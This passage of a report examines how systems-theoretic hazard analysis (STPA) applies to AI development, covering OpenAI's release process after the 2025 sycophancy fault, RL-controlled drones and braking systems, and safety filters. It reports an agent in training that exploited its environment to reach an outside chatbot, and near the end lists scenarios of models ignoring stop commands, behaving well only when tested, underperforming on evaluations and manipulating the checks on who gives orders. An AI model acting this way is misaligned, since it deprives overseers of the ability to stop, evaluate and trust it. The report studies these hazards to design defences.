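The change to the decision rule is the most direct repair of the 2025 fault. OpenAI committed itself to blocking launches on qualitative evidence if necessary, which gives testers' judgement a weight it had lacked. The sycophancy evaluation gives the people deciding firmer evidence than an impression that the model is slightly off. Without the new rule, however, OpenAI might have treated a bad sycophancy score as it treated its deception scores, as a figure to watch. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision seems to have depended on both a test and the willingness to act on it.

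The volunteers may help less than they appear to. If they mostly give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, as other users do, OpenAI will get more of the feedback that misled it in April 2025. Their written comments are more likely to reveal a problem, if someone reads them before launch.

The faster stop repairs another control loop. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September 2026 an agent in training exploited a fault in its closed environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they exclude any delay in giving that order. If most of the delay in September came from working out what the agent was doing, the new system would have saved little time. OpenAI could save more time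 by having the alert stop the job automatically, and it now does this when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

Two other changes add people who might object. In November, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, including METR, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This adds feedback from people who do not share the staff's interest in a launch, but they still need someone inside the company to act on any problem they find. Employees can also nominate any incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish. An employee whose objection fails before a launch can therefore draw attention to the problem again if it later causes an incident.

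On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move part of the review from the finished model to the decision to train, the stage at which the compute committee sits in the worked example. OpenAI regards a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal, and concedes that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

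### What an analyst could have found in early 2025

An analyst working inside OpenAI in early 2025 could have found most of these faults from the release procedure alone. A list of the pre-launch checks, marking which ones could stop a launch, would have shown that the testers' impressions could not. A diagram of the thumbs-up data's path would have shown that it fed both the training reward and the user test. To see why that is dangerous, the analyst would have needed to know that training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, which is basic knowledge in the field and not specific to GPT-4o.

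It is less clear that the analyst would have named sycophancy. The analyst could not have inferred it from the four types of unsafe control action, and a control diagram shows only that a test might be missing something. But OpenAI writes that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and that the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, has a copy of the first post-mortem that links to a section on avoiding sycophancy in the Model Spec dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. An analyst who compared that document with the release tests, rule by rule, would have found a rule against sycophancy and no test for it.

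That comparison looks easier in hindsight than it was. The Model Spec contains many rules, and OpenAI admits that it was still working to improve its confidence in areas its evaluations did not cover, so sycophancy might have been one gap on a long, unranked list. But the new reward signal was a reason to test for sycophancy, because it rewarded the model for pleasing users. The researchers who studied emotional reliance could probably have pointed this out if anyone had asked them to review the release.

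The analyst could not have learned from any of this that the April update in particular would be sycophantic, or how badly. OpenAI had to measure the trained model to find that out. It also needed a limit to judge the result against, since earlier versions of GPT-4o were probably somewhat sycophantic too. One possible limit is the score of the version already in use, much as OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. That limit would stop an update from making the problem worse, but it wouldn't reduce the sycophancy already there.

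## A drone and a braking system: when the trained network is the controller

In OpenAI's release decisions, people were the controllers and the trained model was the controlled process. Most of the earlier cases had the same arrangement, but in the insulin case a learned algorithm chose the doses. The trained model is also the controller in a drone that has learned to fly itself and a car that has learned when to brake. These two systems test STPA where it is weakest, because the analyst has to explain why a controller would act unsafely when nobody can read how it decides.

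### Requirements for a delivery drone

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The US Army funded the work as part of research on machine learning in armaments, but the example is a simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest. The quadcopter has a laser rangefinder, satellite positioning and motion sensors, and one neural network flies the whole mission.

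The drone must fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver its package within 0.5 metres of the target. The analysis lists four losses: death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. The three hazards are that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, does not reach its destination, or does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The first hazard leads to two constraints: the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the violation must be detected and a collision prevented.

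This step is the same as in ordinary STPA, and the list would not change if a person were flying the drone. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a related method that also begins with requirements that do not depend on the technology. In its example, a vehicle must complete at least 60% of its missions, and a hazard study found that about 20 time steps in an unsafe zone could put the cargo at substantial risk.

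### Training before loss scenarios

The network in this drone turns sensor readings directly into flight commands. A conventional drone has separate modules for perception, path planning and motor control, so an engineer can examine how an error in one would affect the next. Senczyszyn and colleagues could not find loss scenarios this way, so they trained the network first and then looked for them by experiment.

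Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into three subtasks instead of using a control structure: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The network learns the whole mission at once, but testers can examine each subtask separately. The subtasks were identified from the paths of successful flights, although any drone pilot could have listed the same three before training.

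For the second subtask, they treated "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action, though the network has no such command. They listed four unsafe versions of it: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, takes avoiding action when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly. These entries don't depend on the trained network either.

Training took 20 million time steps, after 50 trials to choose settings such as the learning rate. In the obstacle-avoidance test, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a point on the other side.

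| Obstacle and wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| One tree, 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| One tree, 9 metres per second | 55% |
| One tree, 18 metres per second | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

An analyst could have guessed before training that wind would make the task harder, but not that the success rate would fall so sharply between 4.5 and 9 metres per second. These figures are rough because the main conditions had only 20 flights each. A drone that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 flights without a failure.

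With one tree and no wind, every flight succeeded in reaching the target, but the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than 0.25 metres, which is the first hazard on the list. (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier presentation, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, that the drone kept the minimum separation in this condition.) The 2026 paper nevertheless concludes that the drone is safe to deploy around similar obstacles in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, although one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a worst-case method.

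Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the fourth entry, reacting too weakly. But in wind the drone also overreacted, and no entry covers overreacting to a real obstacle. The *STPA Handbook* advises checking for excessive as well as insufficient action, and an analyst who did so would have added the missing entry before training.

RL-STPA also calls for tests with noisy or delayed sensor readings, a partly blocked view, slow motors, fog and moving obstacles. The published results cover only wind and the arrangement of trees. Eight kinds of disturbance at five levels each make 390,625 combinations (5^8), so testing every combination with 20 flights would take about 7.8 million flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating on the most critical combinations, and acknowledge that this may miss rare failures.

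### From test results back to training

The test results lead to two kinds of safety requirement. One limits the conditions in which the drone may fly, for example by setting a maximum wind speed. The other changes the training. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a stage of three million time steps at each wind level and changed the reward to penalize the drone for coming too close to obstacles.

The paper leaves out the results of retraining for lack of space. According to the 2025 presentation, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, which still leaves one failure in 20. The presentation gives no figures for how close the retrained drone came to the trees. Retraining produces a different controller, so the earlier results no longer describe it. In RL-STPA, the analysts therefore test the subtasks again.

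Both changes correct omissions that an analyst could probably have found before the first training run. The 0.25-metre constraint already existed, so the analyst could have checked whether the reward enforced it. The analyst could also have compared the training conditions with the weather in which the drone would fly. Like a comparison of OpenAI's Model Spec with its release tests, this would have exposed a gap, because the training didn't include wind. But finding out how much wind the drone could handle required flights.

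### The stages of development as control loops

An earlier method, DeepSTPA, includes such training decisions in its map of the system. Qi, Dong and colleagues developed it in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) after surveying 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Of these, 29 modelled only the system's operation after deployment, and two also covered development. Engineers can usually trace an ordinary machine's failure in operation to its cause, but the cause of a trained model's failure may lie in the data, the network's design or the training process, none of which appears on a map of the finished product.

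The survey also found that every paper treated the learned model as a single component. To address both gaps, Qi and colleagues drew data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment as stages with control actions and feedback, and extended the diagram down to the layers of the network. For reinforcement learning, the first stage is preparing the environment, which includes writing the reward and the simulated scenarios.

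They applied DeepSTPA to an automatic emergency braking system from *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017). Every tenth of a second, the system's network chooses between no braking and three strengths of braking, based on the car's speed and a pedestrian's position. The analysis gave five examples of unsafe control actions.

| Part of the map | Unsafe control action | Would a plain STPA of the operating car find it? |
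|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | The reward is incomplete | No |
| Training | The developer chooses the wrong training settings | No |
| Operation | The braking system does not give the correct signal | Yes |
| Network layers | A layer extracts too little information from its input | No |
| Network layers | The network misjudges the value of its best action | No |

The two entries about development are the most useful addition, and the braking system's reward shows how an analyst could follow up the first of them. Chae and colleagues wanted the car to avoid collisions without braking needlessly. Their reward has two penalties, which with their settings are:

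penalty for braking = (0.001 × distance² + 0.1) × speed lost

penalty for a collision = 0.01 × speed² + 100

The first term discourages braking far from the pedestrian. The second term depends on speed because otherwise, as Chae and colleagues explain, the car would have no reason to slow down when a collision was unavoidable. A reward without that term would be incomplete in DeepSTPA's sense, and an engineer could see this from the formula before training.

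The formula also gives the car little incentive to slow down before an unavoidable collision. With speeds entered in metres per second, the penalty is 102.8 points for a collision at 60 km/h and 100.1 for one at 10 km/h, so slowing down saves fewer than three points, minus the penalty for braking. An analyst could flag this before training but would need the trained network to find out whether it mattered. In simulation it apparently did not, because the car braked fully when it could not avoid hitting the pedestrian.

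Chae and colleagues found another problem only when they trained the network. Collisions were so rare that the stored training examples contained few of them, and learning was unstable. They added a separate "trauma memory" containing only collisions, and drew 10 of the 42 examples in each training batch from it. Learning then stabilized after about 2,000 simulated encounters. They tested the trained network 10,000 times at each of several warning times. This is far stronger evidence than 20 flights, although the simulation contained only a straight road and one pedestrian.

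The entries about network layers are less convincing. One concerns a convolutional layer, a type often used to process images, but the network that Chae and colleagues describe has none. It passes 15 input numbers through five fully connected layers. Qi and colleagues also recommend that training reuse past experience, which the braking system already did. Both points seem to come from general knowledge of deep reinforcement learning rather than this network. The last entry describes a real difficulty in such systems but does not specify when the car would fail to brake. Under the handbook's rules, both layer entries also belong in the fourth step because they are causes of unsafe braking.

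Qi and colleagues rate plain STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and their own method as doing so "comprehensively", though more slowly and with more difficulty. They give no counts to support these ratings, and their baseline was another team's analysis of a braking system in operation. Plain STPA can cover developers if the analyst includes them in the system boundary, as Rismani and colleagues later did, so the survey is better evidence of where analysts had been drawing that boundary than of a limit of STPA.

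### Limits outside the network

The drone's second constraint requires something to detect when the drone is too close to an obstacle and prevent a collision. Senczyszyn and colleagues do not specify what should do this. An ordinary control structure would have exposed the gap, and an analyst can draw one without knowing what is inside the network.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, did this for a planned US Air Force test before anyone had built the system. A network would fly an aircraft into formation with a piloted one, and a safety filter would check each of its commands. If a command is safe, the filter passes it on. Otherwise the filter sends the safe command closest to it:

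minimize ‖desired command − actual command‖², subject to all the safety conditions

The conditions must account for future motion, because an aircraft can be far enough from another now and still be approaching too fast to avoid it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delivery drone is flying towards a tree at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so a filter that enforces the 0.25-metre limit by braking must start at least 10.25 metres from the tree. This calculation requires the drone's speed and how quickly it can brake, but no knowledge of the network.

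Hobbs and colleagues found only one explanation for the network sending a dangerous command, which was training that ignored the safety constraints. This is about as informative as the "improper design and training" in the analysis of the insulin controller. They found nine explanations for the filter sending a dangerous command, each with its own requirement. These include a wrong position report, a badly entered separation distance, and a speed sent in feet per second to software that expects knots. STPA produced much more detail about the filter because the filter's designers could specify what it should do.

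A similar analysis preceded test flights of a real aircraft. In July 2023, learned controllers flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe how the test team assumed that the network "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the protections around it would cope. Three sessions, including training in the method, took 11 days and produced three main findings:

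- The command limiter checked that each command was within a permitted range, but not whether a combination or sequence of commands was dangerous. The network could swing the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without exceeding a limit.
- The team could not easily change the speed and altitude at which the aircraft would disable the network, so it could not test this protection without flying to the real limits.
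- The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control when it was.

None of these findings required predicting what the network would do. But the aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team had to compensate for some of the faults with test procedures. Bowers and Thomas therefore recommend using STPA during design.

A filter that keeps the drone away from trees cannot make it deliver the package, and it may fail if the rangefinder is wrong. Engineers must also be able to define a dangerous command in advance. They can do this with distances and speeds, but nobody has a comparable formula for harmful advice from a chatbot.

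### STPA step by step

The table sets out how much of each step analysts could complete for the drone and the braking system before training.

| Part of STPA | Possible without a trained network | Requires a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Losses, hazards and constraints | All of it | Nothing |
| Control structure | The developers, sensors, filters and pilots around the network | Any division of the network's own decision-making |
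| Unsafe control actions | Writing the entries | Finding out which ones occur and how often |
| Loss scenarios outside the network | Tracing wrong feedback, lost commands and broken equipment | Measuring how well the network copes with them |
| Loss scenarios inside the network | Checking the reward and training conditions for omissions | Finding the situations in which the network acts unsafely |

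The handbook's method stops fitting the trained network partway through the fourth step. Two of its four causes of unsafe behaviour by a controller still apply. The computer running the network can fail, and another controller can give the network a bad instruction. The other two are a faulty decision rule and a wrong process model, and a network trained to turn sensor readings into commands may not separate them. Suppose the drone clips a tree in a strong wind. The estimated distance may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the turn too small. With a conventional autopilot, an engineer could look up the estimated distance in a log. This network need not produce such an estimate, so the engineer may be unable to tell which explanation is right.

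The remedies also differ. An engineer who finds a faulty rule in ordinary software can correct it and check the lines that changed. Senczyszyn and colleagues identified statistical links between conditions and failures, but acknowledge that they only partly understand the causes. They can therefore restrict where the drone flies, or retrain its network and repeat the tests.

A team can still plan those tests before training by choosing the wind speeds, the obstacles and the highest failure rate it will accept. That rate determines how many flights the team needs. To show with 95% confidence that the drone fails in fewer than 1% of flights under a given condition, the team needs about 300 flights without a failure. That is 15 times as many as the drone made in each of the main conditions.

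## How much must be known about the model

Defenders of STPA can answer the objection with three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that analysts can list unsafe control actions before training. The second is that this list gives a company useful constraints. The third is that a company with such an analysis no longer needs to forecast what its model will be like. The cases support the first claim well and the second in part, but they are mostly evidence against the third.

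### Listing unsafe control actions before training

Analysts have several times completed a hazard analysis without relying on details of a trained model. Google's engineers found flaws in the road-closure system when they had only a design document. Hobbs and colleagues analyzed the formation-flying aircraft before anyone had built it. In the delivery drone analysis, none of the entries depended on the drone's trained network.

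Engineers normally verify software by comparing it with a specification of what it should do in each situation. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, explains that a learned model has no explicit specification to verify it against, only one implicit in the data and the training objective. An STPA largely avoids this difficulty because most of its entries concern the people and ordinary programs around the model, and somebody can write down what those should do.

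The lists have had gaps, mostly in the contexts. The drone's list left out overreacting to a real obstacle, and the four types of unsafe control action would not have led an analyst at OpenAI to sycophancy. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, gives another example. A model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see the problem with using costs.

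Before training, an analyst could have written the entry "The team chooses a training target that understates some patients' needs," but only someone who knew how healthcare spending differs between groups would have thought of it. The blood-culture orders in the sepsis records were a similar case. In both, the missing knowledge was about medicine and society, and a company could have got it by asking the right person. New abilities are harder to anticipate because there may be no one who has the relevant knowledge.

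### Constraints worth having

A constraint is worth having if following it would prevent some harm and people would not have followed it anyway. Several constraints meet both conditions. A notice of the pending quota cut would have given Google's engineers 30 days to cancel it. A check on what graders receive would probably have caught the training errors at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's later rule, that doubts about a model's behaviour can block a launch, might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

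Other results are weaker. Most of the measures proposed for the Aerospace Corporation's text tool were ordinary project management, and the requirement on its true-negative rate could not achieve its purpose. The drone's developers had a constraint on distance from obstacles, but the reward they first used to train the network did not enforce it.

An organization may correctly identify a hazard and still fail to address it. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank in which the risk department found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run on its deposits. In STPA terms, the controller received accurate feedback and altered its process model until the feedback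 no longer indicated a need for action.

A company could treat its constraints on model releases the way Google treats its error budgets. The standard textbook on site reliability engineering says an error budget takes the politics out of the decision to stop releases. Kroll and colleagues think it only moves the politics earlier, because it works by getting leaders to commit themselves before a particular launch is at stake. Leaders can often still override the budget, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

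Researchers have also long disagreed about whether added controls help at all. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, blamed accidents in complex technology on its complexity, and each new control adds some. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson answers that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Google's waiting period for quota cuts fits both views, since it was an extra control that achieved nothing, and an engineer who drew the feedback path would have seen why. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it can reduce both risk and complexity.

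### What a company still has to forecast

The table separates what analysts could establish from the pipeline alone from what depended on the trained model or on research into training.

| Case | Established without predicting the model | Needed knowledge of the model or of training |
|---|---|---|
| Google's quota program | Nobody would get notice of a pending cut | Nothing, since engineers could read the program |
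| Sepsis alert | The records contain signs of a doctor's suspicion | How heavily the model relies on them |
| Insulin controller | Which patients the simulation leaves out | Which patients would get the wrong dose |
| Coding agent | A stop command can arrive after the code is running | How often the agent ignores a cancellation |
| Google's training penalty | A grader receives the model's reasoning | How much the model learns to leave out |
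| GPT-4o update | The release tests do not cover a published rule | Whether this update breaks the rule, and how badly |
| Delivery drone | The training includes no wind | How much wind the drone can handle |
| Valkyrie jet | The limiter ignores dangerous sequences of commands | Nothing, since the test team assumed the worst |

Only two rows have nothing in the last column. One concerns an ordinary program. In the other, the test team did not forecast the network's behavior and instead assumed that it might do anything at any time. That works for an aircraft because engineers can limit its speed and altitude regardless of what the network outputs. A company that assumed the same of a language model would need a safeguard against every conceivable ability before each release. It could not build them all, so it has to guess which ones to build.

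The guess can be rough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safeguard takes 16 weeks and $4 million to build, and each week's delay to a launch costs $2 million. If the company starts building it at the beginning of a ten-week training run and the model turns out to need it, the launch is six weeks late. If the company waits until the run is over, the launch is 16 weeks late. Starting early therefore saves $20 million if the model has the ability, and wastes $4 million if it does not. With *p* as the probability that the model has the ability, the company should start early if

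20 × *p* > 4 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/6.

The company needs to know only whether the probability is above or below about 17%. A wrong guess costs it money, but nobody is harmed as long as the evaluation detects the ability and the release board refuses to launch without the safeguard. A good constraint therefore reduces how accurate the forecast must be, but the company still has to make one.

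This also gives critics who prefer quantitative risk models part of what they want. Leveson developed STAMP partly because she thinks the probabilities in such models can't be known. She is probably right about loss of control at present. But when a company decides what to build first, it relies on an estimate of these probabilities, even if it doesn't write one down.

Forecasts matter most when events move too fast for a controller to respond to feedback. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Steve Barrett and colleagues note that the controller may then have to act on predictions, and that predictions about a complex, fast AI system may be poor. In the worked example, a company that fails the delay inequality is in this situation. It can hold updates back until it has evaluated them or rely on forecasts of what they will do.

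### Entries that depend on the word "dangerous"

An entry such as "The release board releases a model that is dangerous" is uninformative as it stands, because it covers every bad release without helping anyone recognize one. Critics conclude that the useful work starts when there is a model to measure.

As in the worked example, the company can settle before then which ability or tendency counts as dangerous, how to test for it and who receives the score. Someone must also have the power to refuse. If the plan lacks any of these, the analyst has found a fault in it.

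OpenAI's releases show that it matters both whether a behavior is measured and whether a bad result can stop a launch. When the company released the GPT-4o update, it had no test for sycophancy, and a bad result on its tests for deception did not generally stop a launch.

The reply is less convincing where people disagree about what counts as harm. Rismani and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally applied STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash, whereas the harms of AI are contested and depend on context. For example, no measurement can settle when a model agrees with a user too much. An analyst can require the company to name the person who sets the limit, but two sensible people might set very different ones.

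An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, criticizes "if-then" reasoning about AI more generally. It argues that developers should start from the harm, rather than declare some property of a model to be a hazard and then work out how it could lead to harm. Its example is people who suffered mental or physical harm after using chatbots. Developers had built filters for forbidden content, but people held very long conversations, in which a model's safety training becomes less effective.

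STPA goes in the recommended direction, from losses to hazards to control actions. An analyst who started from harm to a user would ask what the release board knows about how people use the product, and might discover that every safety test was a short exchange. But the constraints that an STPA produces are often if-then rules about the model, including the rules on abilities and safeguards in the worked example. Starting from the loss will not help if nobody thinks to ask about long conversations.

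### Evaluating the model instead

The Knight essay finds many of the criticisms of model-centred regulation compelling, but it also reports a practical argument from supporters. One developer's model may end up in thousands of products. A safeguard added during training or before release can reduce misuse in all of them, while analysing one product protects only that product's users.

The argument is a good reason to evaluate models, but evaluation has limits. Dietterich (2025), a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, contrasts safety engineering with the usual way of training models, which does not guarantee that the model will meet the safety requirements. Learning theory offers only statistical guarantees, and only for inputs that resemble the training data. If the system mostly operates in situations that the data covered poorly, its errors can be arbitrarily large.

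Dietterich cites one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving truck met that standard, a company would need about 300 million hours of driving without a death. That would take one truck about 34,000 years of continuous driving, or a fleet of 10,000 trucks about three and a half years, but only if nobody changed the software in that time.

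Safety engineers therefore tend to accept the premise of the objection and look for protection outside the model. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave. Engineers consider this infeasible for machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby aim to trust the learned parts as little as possible.

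Industry has begun to work this way. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a proposal from Amazon Robotics for a safety supervisor that would operate while a robot is running. Negri notes that established machine-safety standards assume engineers fully specify a machine's behaviour when they design it. His team used STPA to derive the supervisor's architecture, but the supervisor was still in development in March 2026, so there are no results to judge it by.

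Kroll and Berzins warn that even the limited claim that anything the system learns within set bounds will be safe depends on assumptions that engineers find hard to validate. For a chatbot, the supervisor would probably have to be another trained model.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, one of the three who adapted STPA to AI projects, went further in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he applied Leveson's lessons to AI and argued that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, he called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and complained that researchers confuse the safety of a system with the reliability of a model.

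If safety depends on the context of use, a developer that sells a general-purpose model cannot finish its hazard analysis, because it doesn't know most of the contexts in which customers will use the model. This would limit STPA as much as it limits model evaluation. The developer can still analyze its own data teams, graders and release board, as long as it doesn't present the result as an analysis of what customers will do.

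A diagram of a company cannot show how its coding agent behaves, so pipeline analysis does not replace testing the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* presents its methods as a complement to such tests.

### Models that work against their safeguards

Brakes and quota systems do not try to defeat the people who control them. A sufficiently capable model might, and the control loop in STPA was not designed with such a process in mind. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless include this possibility in their loss scenarios:

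- The model has goals of its own and obeys a command to stop only when the command does not interfere with them.
- The model behaves well in tests because it recognizes them, and pursues its real goals when detection is unlikely.
- The model performs below its ability before release, so the company builds safeguards for a weaker system.
- The model manipulates the system that checks who is giving orders, so that a genuine order appears to come from an impostor.

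They also describe a model that disobeys because it understands the situation better than the controller and sees that the command would create a hazard. Requiring the model to always obey would make that case worse. But a company that gave the model discretion would have trouble telling this kind of disobedience from the others.

An analyst can write such scenarios before training and derive constraints that do not rely on the model's cooperation. In the worked example, the duty officer needed a reading from the chips because the scheduling software could report a pause that had not happened. The same reading would expose a model that continued on purpose. Keeping passwords and permissions out of the model's reach also does not rely on its cooperation.

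Evaluations are harder to protect because no instrument independently measures an ability that a model conceals. Hazard H1 in the worked example concerns safeguards that do not match a model's *measured* abilities. If a model deliberately did badly in its tests, the company would therefore not count as being in the hazardous state, even if its safeguards were too weak for the model's actual abilities.

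Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA can be used anyway, because engineers already apply it to systems that include people, who can be hard to understand and may deceive. A chief executive controls an organization that is collectively far more intelligent than any one person. They admit that the comparison may not hold, because an AI system may be much faster, pursue its objective under much stronger pressure, and deceive on a larger scale. The comparison is also weak because an executive can learn about one dishonest employee from another, whereas many copies of the same model might all keep the same secret.

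They are frank about where their framework stops. It does not address alignment, the problem of giving a model the right goals. It covers systems in operation, not their design or development, and assumes one human controller above a process that contains the AI. They leave out several kinds of system:

- systems with multiple AI agents
- systems that improve themselves or modify their own training process
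- systems in which no single controller exists
- systems whose controller is partly human and partly AI

Self-modifying systems are probably the most serious omission for anyone analyzing a training pipeline. A control structure places the training process above the model, but a model that can change its own training also controls that process. A control structure drawn before the run may therefore be wrong by the end. An analyst can add an upward control action from the model to the training process and ask when it would be unsafe, but will find it hard to predict what the system will look like after several rounds of changes.

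The framework also does not address whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. Barrett and colleagues regard its use for artificial general intelligence or superintelligence as an open question, on which there can be no evidence yet. They argue that even if such a system were uncontrollable, drawing its control structure could show designers that they cannot control what they are planning and therefore should not build it.

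That answer is plausible for some designs. If every possible response takes longer than the harm, the delay inequality is enough to reject the plan. But the analyst must estimate the time to harm, which is again a forecast about the model. The people who receive the finding must also be willing to act on it. In another of the paper's scenarios, controllers know they should take a system offline but refuse because they depend on its revenue or services.

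### Different analysts and unfinished lists

Carlucci and colleagues expected other analysts to get different results from the same documents. They consider this normal for such methods, which are meant to let other people audit an analyst's judgements, not to replace judgement. This is a fair defence if somebody does the audit. A reviewer can see that a table has no entry for a late stop, but a controller missing from the map is harder to notice because it leaves no empty cell.

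Barrett and colleagues know of no technique, including STPA, that can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Dobbe complains that the first International AI Safety Report lists risks without discussing how complete the list is or how its writers chose them.

A company can at least estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The comparison of STPA and FMEA on a collision-avoidance system allows a similar calculation. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 13 in common, so STPA found 62% of the hazards that FMEA found. If STPA found the same share of all hazards, there were about 36 (22 × 21 / 13). The two methods together found 30, so they missed about six.

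The calculation assumes the lists are independent. But the same researchers made both, and people tend to overlook the same things twice, so the number missed was probably higher than estimated. Using two separate teams would give a better estimate but cost twice as much.

A long and careful analysis can also create false confidence. Kroll and colleagues stress that an analysis is valid only within its own frame, and that the more detail the frame contains, the more easily people mistake a pass for proof of safety. They also leave open whether STAMP's tools need to change for systems that get their specification from data. Qi and colleagues believed the tools do need to change and extended the map into the layers of the network, but those entries were the least convincing part of their method.

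### Time and change

Leveson (2024) writes in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that the systems approach allows methods that are "orders of magnitude less expensive" than the older ones. The evidence from the cases is more mixed. In the Stuttgart experiment, students took longer with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, though their tasks were small and Leveson's claim is mainly about very complex systems. Google's engineers spent about 27 hours on a fifth of the road-closure system. At that rate the whole system would have taken about 135 hours, and a frontier developer's pipeline is much larger.

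The analysis costs little compared with a large training run. Finding the right people is likely to be harder than paying them, because the work needs staff who know the data, the graders and the release process, and they are usually busy with the next model.

Change is a more serious problem, as the frequent revisions of Anthropic's policy show. Analysts do not have to start again after each change, because every entry in the table names a controller and an action. If the company replaces its release board, they can redo the board's row and check which other controllers relied on the board for information. But someone has to tell them about the change, or the company will keep using an analysis that describes its old organization.

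The analysis can also become a formality. Kroll and colleagues borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for documentation that staff produce to satisfy a requirement but that nobody uses to make decisions. A company could fill in all sixteen cells of a table like the one in the worked example without changing any of its releases.

### Foresight and hindsight

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from incidents that analysts already understood, such as Google's quota outage and the GPT-4o update. An analyst who knows what went wrong also knows which of the many arrows missing from the control diagram to look for.

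Kroll and colleagues argue that well-known industrial disasters were not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards and did not act. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather. People can therefore recognize such a hazard in time, but we can't tell from this how often their warnings are right, because false alarms are rarely written about.

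The opposite error is also hard to detect. A company that adopts STPA and then has a year without accidents cannot tell from that alone whether its system was safe or whether STPA prevented anything.

Long lists of scenarios make the problem worse. The analysis of the coding agent began with about 250 loss scenarios, and the next incident at almost any AI company would probably resemble one of them. That resemblance would be weak evidence for the analysis unless the analysts had said beforehand which scenarios they would act on first.

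The best existing evidence avoids some of these problems. It comes from the flaws that Google's analysts identified before outages and from the Electric Power Research Institute's blind study. No AI developer has published a comparable test, though one would be simple to arrange. Before a training run, one team could use STPA to write a ranked list of twenty scenarios, while a second team spent the same number of hours writing its own list without STPA. Someone outside both teams would keep the lists until a year after release, then count how many of the incidents were on each.
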